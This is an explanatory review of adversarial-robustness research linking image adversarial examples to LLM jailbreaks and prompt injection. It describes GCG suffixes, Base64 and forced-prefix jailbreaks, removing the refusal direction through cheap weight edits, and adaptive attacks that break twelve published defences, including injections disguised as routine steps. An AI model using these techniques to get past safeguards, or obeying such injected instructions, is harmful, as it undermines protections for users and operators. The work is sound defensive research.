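| Splitting tokens into smaller pieces | 79% → 52% | Plain harmful requests succeed more often (11%, up from 6%) |
| Training on human-written attacks | 96% → 95% | Answer quality falls slightly |

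The success of the perplexity filter surprised Jain and colleagues, because attackers of image classifiers can usually beat a detector by adding it to the loss and fooling both systems at once. When the researchers added perplexity to GCG's loss, the search could not both lower perplexity and jailbreak the model, and the attack worked no better than making the request without a suffix. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better, and about a third got past the filter. An attacker with full knowledge of the paraphrasing model could beat the paraphrasing defense more easily. The researchers found a prompt that made one such model repeat the attack string word for word.

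Adversarial training failed because it took too much computation. Madry's method needs new attacks at every training step, and one GCG attack could take hours on several processors. Jain and colleagues used Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts instead of generating new attacks, but this hardly helped. When they also penalised the model for harmful answers, it ended up repeating words such as "cannot".

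They estimated that attacks on language models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. To reflect this in threat models, they proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input, since nobody checks a chatbot's input for small changes. They also wanted researchers to concentrate on grey-box attackers, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals by further training and doesn't need a clever prompt.

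This proposal depends on attacks continuing to require a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues wrote that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They had also left out jailbreaks written by people, which require almost no computation and can read like normal English, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to block them. Later tests against attackers who knew the defence were much harsher.

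### Two ways for safety training to fail

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why adversarial examples exist for image classifiers, arguing that they are "features, not bugs". On this view, pictures contain faint patterns that people overlook but that do help predict the right label. A classifier learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the picture. Attacks transfer because different models learn the same patterns from similar data.

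Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks work because of two failure modes in how developers train chatbots. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt brings the model's safety training into conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. In the second, mismatched generalisation, a prompt uses a skill that the model learned in pretraining but that its safety training didn't cover.

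To test the first idea, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to start its answer with an enthusiastic phrase that would be odd to follow with a refusal. It answered 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required phrase was just "Hello!", which a refusal could easily follow. To test the second, they wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 can read Base64, but its safety training probably contained none, and it answered 34% of these requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. Better models can therefore be easier to attack in some ways, and they argue that larger models and more data alone will not solve either problem.

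Combining the tricks worked best. For each of the 32 requests in Wei and colleagues' main set, at least one of 28 methods succeeded against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best methods succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude. Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's weights or training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model could resist individually.

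Of the two explanations, mismatched generalisation is closer to the one for images, since both trace the failure to the training data. But a classifier that relies on faint patterns misclassifies the picture, while GPT-4 interpreted the encoded request correctly and answered it. Competing objectives has no obvious counterpart in images, because an ordinary classifier is trained for only one objective.

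### Refusals a few words deep

GCG targets only the opening of a reply, and later research helps explain why that is enough. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model produces. They compared models before and after safety training using KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' predictions for the next token differ. On harmful answers, the difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that.

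The researchers also tested the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to teach it to begin one.

Safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers on their own, but they did so more than half the time once researchers supplied enough of the opening of a harmful answer. A little further training also undid the refusals. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of its answers.

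Part of the reason is that people rarely write training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Once a model has learned to refuse from the first word, it also stops producing harmful openings during training, so it isn't trained to recover from them.

The training gradient is also usually larger at the start of a refusal than later in it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. At the start of a reply, p might be 0.2, which gives a gradient of −0.8. After "I cannot fulfil your", the next word is almost certain, and with p = 0.99 the gradient is only −0.01. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens affect everything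 after them, so they also receive training signal from later parts of the reply.

In both the image account and this one, the model learned exactly what its training rewarded. Shallow refusals look easier to fix, though, because developers can train on the missing cases. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which often made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports changes that last through the whole answer. These researchers tested their own methods, however, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow.

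A model with shallow safety training may still recognize harmful text, even when it doesn't act on that recognition. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The internal state at the marker clearly showed that the text was harmful. The models kept writing even though this signal grew stronger as the answer went on.

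### A direction for refusal

Those internal states, called activations, are lists of thousands of numbers, one list for each token at each layer. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations separately over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in this space.

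"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identified a direction in the activations of each of 13 open models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous". Editing the weights makes the removal permanent and costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-weight model.

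Arditi and colleagues also looked at what an adversarial suffix does inside a small model, Qwen 1.8B. Adding the suffix made harmful requests look like harmless ones along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to refusal normally focus on the request, but they focused on the adversarial suffix when it was present. Similarly, in the iCub robot's vision system, an altered picture of a detergent bottle had the internal representation of a cup. Arditi and colleagues tested only one model and one suffix, however.

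The "features, not bugs" account of adversarial examples fits this finding badly. If adversarial examples exploit patterns that a classifier needs for its accuracy, removing the weakness should make the classifier less accurate, as tends to happen with robust image models. Refusal seems much easier to separate from a model's other abilities. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, the model scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. Scores fell on a test of truthfulness, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

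Later research complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining to give professional advice or saying that a question is incomplete. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. Removing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

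Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments in which jailbreaks stopped models from refusing a request even though the models still registered it as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that different jailbreaks interfere with different signals. While the model read a DAN prompt, the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal remained. With PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, the harm signal was the weak one. Under both attacks, both signals were strong once the model was writing its answer, but by then it was too late to stop it.

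Restoring the harm signal does not fully repair a model either. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), researchers attacked two models by writing the start of their answers for them. Adding the harm signal back led to a higher refusal rate than adding random numbers of the same size, by 34 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other. But the researchers found no setting that restored refusal selectively.

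Researchers have also used the refusal direction to do adversarial training with less computation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes training models to refuse even while the refusal direction is being removed from their activations. Removing it stands in for the worst jailbreak and takes one simple calculation, instead of the long search that had made adversarial training impractical for Jain and colleagues.

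### Researchers change places

The author lists of these papers show the two fields mixing. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr spent years breaking defences for image classifiers before they worked on *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. Zico Kolter, who helped prove the randomised smoothing guarantee in 2019, co-wrote the GCG paper. His co-authors came from Carnegie Mellon University, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The Center supplied computing power, and the US military provided some of the funding.

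Some researchers also came from alignment. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began their work on refusal in a mentoring programme for newcomers to alignment research, and Arditi continued it in another. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, funded both researchers. They produced a new jailbreak, and they thanked Tramèr for computing power and comments on a draft.

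Some of these researchers later joined AI companies or started their own. Andy Zou, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who all worked on the GCG paper, founded Gray Swan AI, which tests and protects AI models. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, and Milad Nasr, his co-author on both 2023 attack papers, went to OpenAI. In October 2025, Carlini and Nasr published a study of jailbreak and prompt injection defences with Tramèr and researchers still at Google DeepMind.

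## Are defences now tested against attackers who know how they work?

Until 2025, researchers mostly did not test language-model defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that someone who knows how a defence works designs to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers instead usually ran a new defence against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or against a general-purpose attack such as GCG that they had not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing to be worse than image researchers' testing had been ten years earlier. Image researchers had begun to insist on adaptive attacks only after many defences had failed.

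### Why old attacks make a defence look good

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know there is a detector, the second knows its type but not its weights, and the third knows everything about it.

Two of the methods trained a neural network to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. On pictures of handwritten digits, these detectors caught about 98% of the attacks by someone who did not know the detectors were there. The attacker who knew everything succeeded every time and had to change the pictures only about 10% more. For one of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with eleven labels, the ten digits plus "adversarial". They ran the usual gradient search for a picture that this combined classifier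 would label as a particular wrong digit.

The 98% figure was correct, but nobody had designed those attacks to get past a detector. Existing attacks leave traces that a detector can learn to recognise, but an attacker who knows about the detector can search for pictures without those traces.

Of the ten methods, five gave no protection against the fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker did not know they were in use, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than some of the original tests had.

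### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can also survive an attack by disrupting the attacker's search. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, making the gradient useless to an attacker while leaving the classifier about as easy to fool as before.

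One of the defences reduced the number of shades in a picture before classifying it. Suppose it rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.52 to 0.521, the rounded value stays at 0.5 and the classifier's output does not change. The gradient is therefore zero, so a gradient search cannot start. But raising the pixel to 0.551, which is within the usual attack budget of about 0.031, changes the rounded value to 0.6. The attacker can still change the classifier's input, but the gradient no longer shows how to do it.

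The way round this is simple. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)). Rounding changes a picture very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend when calculating the gradient that g does nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, calculated at the point g(x).

The attacker still rounds the picture when running the model forwards. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough.

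Other defences hid the gradient with randomness. One enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it randomly inside a border, so a gradient the attacker calculated for one random choice was wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked a large range of random choices at once by averaging the gradient over many of them, which the defence's developers had dismissed as computationally impossible. The classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Still other defences passed the picture through a long chain of calculations, which can shrink the gradient until it is too small to use. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, less than a million-billionth of it is left at the end. Here too, the attacker can replace the difficult part with a rough approximation.

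Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that hid their gradients and partly broke the seventh. The two defences that did not hide their gradients used adversarial training, and their claims held up. Madry's version still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly.

The same researchers listed signs that a test is unreliable because the attack searched badly. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one, so an attack that still fails sometimes must be faulty. An attacker without the gradient should not do better than one who has it. One defence, which re-encoded pixel values as strings of ones and zeros, had shown this second sign. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against attacks copied from another model. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%. The defence included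 adversarial training, which alone would have given about 50%.

### Better habits, same result

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned such warnings into a checklist for people testing defences. It calls the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns that following them without thought will probably do harm. It also notes that outsiders seldom check a defence partly because rebuilding one takes so long. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences as attacking them.

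*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from the top conferences, and their own attacks cut the accuracy of each far below the published figure.

The attacks that broke the thirteen defences needed no new techniques. Many developers had tested their defence by reusing, unchanged, an attack adapted to an earlier one. Others had built complicated attacks where a plain gradient search with a well-chosen loss would have worked better. Some had chosen a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended with an image that the classifier still labelled correctly. One defence used a component that its designers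 had intended to hide the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why that does not work.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents now automate part of this testing. As early as March 2025, the best agent tested in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) broke 21% of the real image defences it was given. The same researchers counted more than thirty published image defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

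### A plateau on small pictures

Because adaptive attacks take so much expert time, some researchers looked for a standard test. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack runs four attacks, one of which does not use the gradient, and needs no adjustment. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks helps even when they are equally strong. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 60 of 100 pictures, and 40 of those pictures are the same, together they fool it on 80.

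Unlike a fixed list of old jailbreaks, AutoAttack searches for new adversarial images for every model it tests, but it does not adapt its methods to the defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, argues that it is usually enough if the leaderboard excludes defences that tend to mislead standard attacks. Its organisers also invite adaptive attacks and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

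The best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the best model on the leaderboard classifies 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly. It classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifiers. None of the 98 models listed is newer than 2024. Adversarial training in various forms is still the main defence that withstands attack, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack absent from training.

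In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described this record to alignment researchers. He said that around 2020, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had been rising so steadily that one could have predicted it would reach about 90% by the time of the talk, but it levelled off. The field had made "very limited progress", he said, on a task that any five-year-old can do, despite some 9,000 papers.

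Carlini also showed how weak published work could be. A defence published at a top security conference was evaluated with its developers' own attack, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to nearly 100%. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is probably following the gradient in the wrong direction. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

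Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he thought nobody could do that for a language-model defence. Attackers of language models optimise a substitute for harm. GCG, for example, tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. When an attack fails, the reason may be a poor substitute rather than a good defence. Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend because there are fewer possible inputs, but said he would have no way of knowing if someone had succeeded. He advised his audience to pick problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first.

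"Very limited progress" is a little harsh, because accuracy under attack rose from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 to 75%. Carlini co-wrote all three studies from 2017, 2018 and 2020, but the results do not depend on his judgement. The researchers published their code, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked accepted that the attacks worked. The thirteenth team did not reply.

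### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who knew how the defences worked, as earlier studies had done for image models. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The attacks fell into four families, all of which repeat the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and try again.

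- Gradient attacks use GCG. The researchers tried this on only one defence, because gradient methods for text are still unreliable.
- In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times. A training program then adjusts the attacking model's weights towards what worked.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates. One language model writes variations on the promising ones, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries.
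- For human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the highest success rate that they report in their main results for an automated attack on each defence.

| Approach | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
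| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Putting a separate filter around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Running a secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers did not test them all in the same way. They also left out defences that fix an assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, since most of their attacks could not have succeeded against them. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated judges make mistakes.

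The defence MELON failed more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs an AI assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading, not from the user. An attack that didn't account for this check succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attacking model had a full description of MELON, it wrote instructions that applied only to the first run, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

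Attack success rates rose most against the two simplest defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The 1% figure overstates how well Spotlighting works, because it comes from a model already trained against prompt injection. When Spotlighting protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked 28% of the time, barely below the 30% without any defence, and the search attack worked 99% of the time. The fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so that test could not have shown whether any defence helped. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended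 model, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise these rates too, but they did not run one.

### Why people still beat programs on text

The contest participants defeated every challenge. In a comparison on 29 scenarios, at least one participant succeeded on each, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since up to 500 people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

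With images, no human could compete with a program, because the program could follow the gradient towards a wrong label, a goal that was easy to check. The gradient is a much poorer guide on text, so GCG relies on many trials, using 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for one suffix of 20 tokens. Often the only reliable score is whether the attack worked, and if every attempt so far has failed, that score doesn't show which came closest. With more detailed scores, the program may learn to raise the score without attacking anything. When Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack had to make a model print a chosen phrase, it learned to repeat the phrase many times in the prompt, because language models tend to echo repeated text.

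A person can invent a new pretext for a harmful action. Many successful injections in the study presented the action as a routine step that the model had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this, because the action appears to be part of fulfilling it. An attack that swaps one word at a time would take a very long time to find such a pretext, but attacks that use a language model to write the prompts found the same one.

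Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language models is more like ordinary computer security than research on image models. Security experts use automated tools, but most new attacks on software come from human ingenuity, except in simple search problems such as guessing passwords. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, and to release it in a form that makes it easy for others to test their attacks on it.

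### Re-tests in 2026

Some researchers have since used adaptive attacks from the start. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures combinations of jailbreak defences, and every result comes from an attacker who knows the defence. The researchers report that they lacked the resources to build such an attack for one of the defences. They also note that their test is harder than the ones the developers used, and that their results do not show the original papers to be wrong.

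Other defences still fail when outsiders test them. JBShield looks for two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and blocks a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers reported that a modified version of GCG succeeded 0% of the time against it on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, instead changed GCG's loss to suppress the model's refusal direction and push the harm signal below JBShield's threshold, which is enough to avoid being blocked. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the best configuration. JBShield's developers had therefore made the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2020, because they tested against an attack that was designed with knowledge of the defence but was too weak.

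Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares the strength of the refusal signal at several layers and tokens. To beat it, an attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the pattern of a harmless prompt, and those aims conflict. Their best attack on their own defence succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but the same two people designed the defence and the attack, as was true of most of the defences that later failed.

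The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks varies considerably between models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful attack of each type on a range of defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. On a small Llama model, the difference was 11.5 points.

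The gap is clearest on recent commercial models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), researchers made 50,000 attempts with methods that disguise a request, for example by encoding or splitting it. At most 0.2% worked, but adaptive attacks, which reframed the request, still succeeded. The researchers also warn against treating a high refusal rate as robustness. Fable 5 seemed to resist one adaptive attack better than other models did, but much of the difference came from its refusal to engage at all.

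### Is the attacker too strong?

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine image defences against black-box attackers of different strengths, to see whether defences that fail against an all-knowing attacker might still work against a weaker one. Carlini said in his talk that image researchers may have chosen too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model.

Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker query the model and know its design and training method. They also reject limits on the attacker's computation. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise refuse to call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

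This conflicts with Jain and colleagues' proposal to limit the attacker's computation in the threat model. The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. The amount of computation an attack needs matters a great deal to a company estimating how many people will get past its deployed classifiers, but hardly at all to a researcher checking whether a defence has removed a weakness.

The objection is weaker for language models than it was for images. Nasr and colleagues' search attack never used a model's weights. When it succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, and an ordinary user could send that many in an afternoon. The attack did have access to each filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide. But the contest participants saw only what the assistant did, and nobody told them whether there was a defence.

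Another reply is that a defence can fail in the worst case and still prevent a lot of ordinary harm. Most attackers are neither experts nor persistent. Even in the contest, fewer than 3% of the submissions against GPT-5 models succeeded. Known attacks can also stay in use for a long time. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a stock phrase that, for 22 months, made OpenAI's models ignore their developers' instructions. Blocking that phrase would have been worthwhile even though it would not have stopped a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

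A filter's usefulness depends partly on how many ordinary tasks it blocks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero and the search attack's from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Unskilled attackers can also move beyond old attacks by copying new ones as soon as experts publish them.

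## Which attacks and which harms should a test count?

Adaptive attacks show whether a defence achieves its developers' goal, but not whether anyone needed that goal achieved. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised image researchers for skipping the second question. They counted well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules, under which the attacker gets a randomly chosen picture and may change it by up to a small fixed amount. Many of these papers gave security as their reason, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of none that had used the rules to protect a real system. Ian Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had helped to make the rules popular, was one of the paper's co-authors.

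### What a real attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have over the input.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
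| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the broadcast example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the original and shuts down the copies. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border around it or film a television screen, and real pirates do all of this. Viewers can see the changes but accept them because they only want to watch the fight.

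The first row is closest to the rules that most image papers used, and Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example of it. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, but if it fails he can usually try an obvious one. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

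The size of a change in pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel may change most of its pixel values a lot, yet hardly anyone will see the difference. Gilmer and colleagues also tested Madry's adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the attack rules it was designed for. When they altered only the background and left the digits easy to read, the classifier failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it. That attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries.

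Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. They argued that a defence which causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures makes a system less secure, because an attacker can simply submit ordinary pictures until one fails. Goodfellow replied that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. He wanted developers to weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expect attackers to turn up. If a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, it pays off when the attacked share of inputs is greater than

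c / (c + g).

For one defence that he had worked on, the break-even share was 7.1%.

### What attackers do in practice

Evidence about real attacks is thin, but most of it supports the critics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks. They think this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

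Their title overstates their evidence. In their conference talk, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attacker who did use gradients would have no reason to announce it. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their finding when arguing that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh the benefits in that field.

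Apruzzese and colleagues also question how researchers measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit its solution and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the human work involved. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

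In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 machine learning practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five described self-driving cars misreading images, and doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The most detailed case was poisoning by insiders. Employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

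A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% reported enough access for white-box evasion, while 34.6% reported enough for black-box evasion. Companies tended to allow either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most published black-box attacks needed. Those attacks would still work where queries are unlimited, so the mismatch is mainly one of emphasis and doesn't prove the attacks useless.

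Chatbots differ from most of these systems because anyone can query them and many people try to break them, but the way people do it fits the older findings. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry kept telling Apruzzese and his colleagues that "real attackers guess". That also fairly describes the users who traded DAN prompts a few months later.

### Why chatbot tests lost their limit

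The small-change rule had weak links to real security, but it did make the problem well defined. For images, the goal is

for every picture x, and every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = the correct label of x.

The right answer depends on the input, which is why the rule needs a limit. For a chatbot, the goal is

for every input x, f(x) is not harmful.

This makes sense without any limit, because the ban does not depend on what the user typed. The jailbreaker belongs in the last row of Gilmer and colleagues' table.

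Some researchers think jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues doubt it, because there are so many ways to express the same knowledge. A user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

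They argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. An attack is hard to define, for example, when a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, so the attack worked by the rule above, but it reveals no new weakness. Researchers have no agreed standard for excluding such cases. They also now consider attackers who retrain the model. This would have been pointless to study with an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. But retraining a chatbot may give the attacker information he wants.

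The meaning of "unlearning" has changed in a similar way. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example, so that the model ends up as if it had never seen it, and exact methods for this exist. For language models it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly which parts of biology count as weapons knowledge.

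The lack of a limit on the size of an attacker's changes also makes solutions harder to find. Randomised smoothing can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer, but jailbreaks have no size limit on which to base such a proof. Defenders have to use methods whose security they can't calculate, and they have no dependable automatic attack to test them with.

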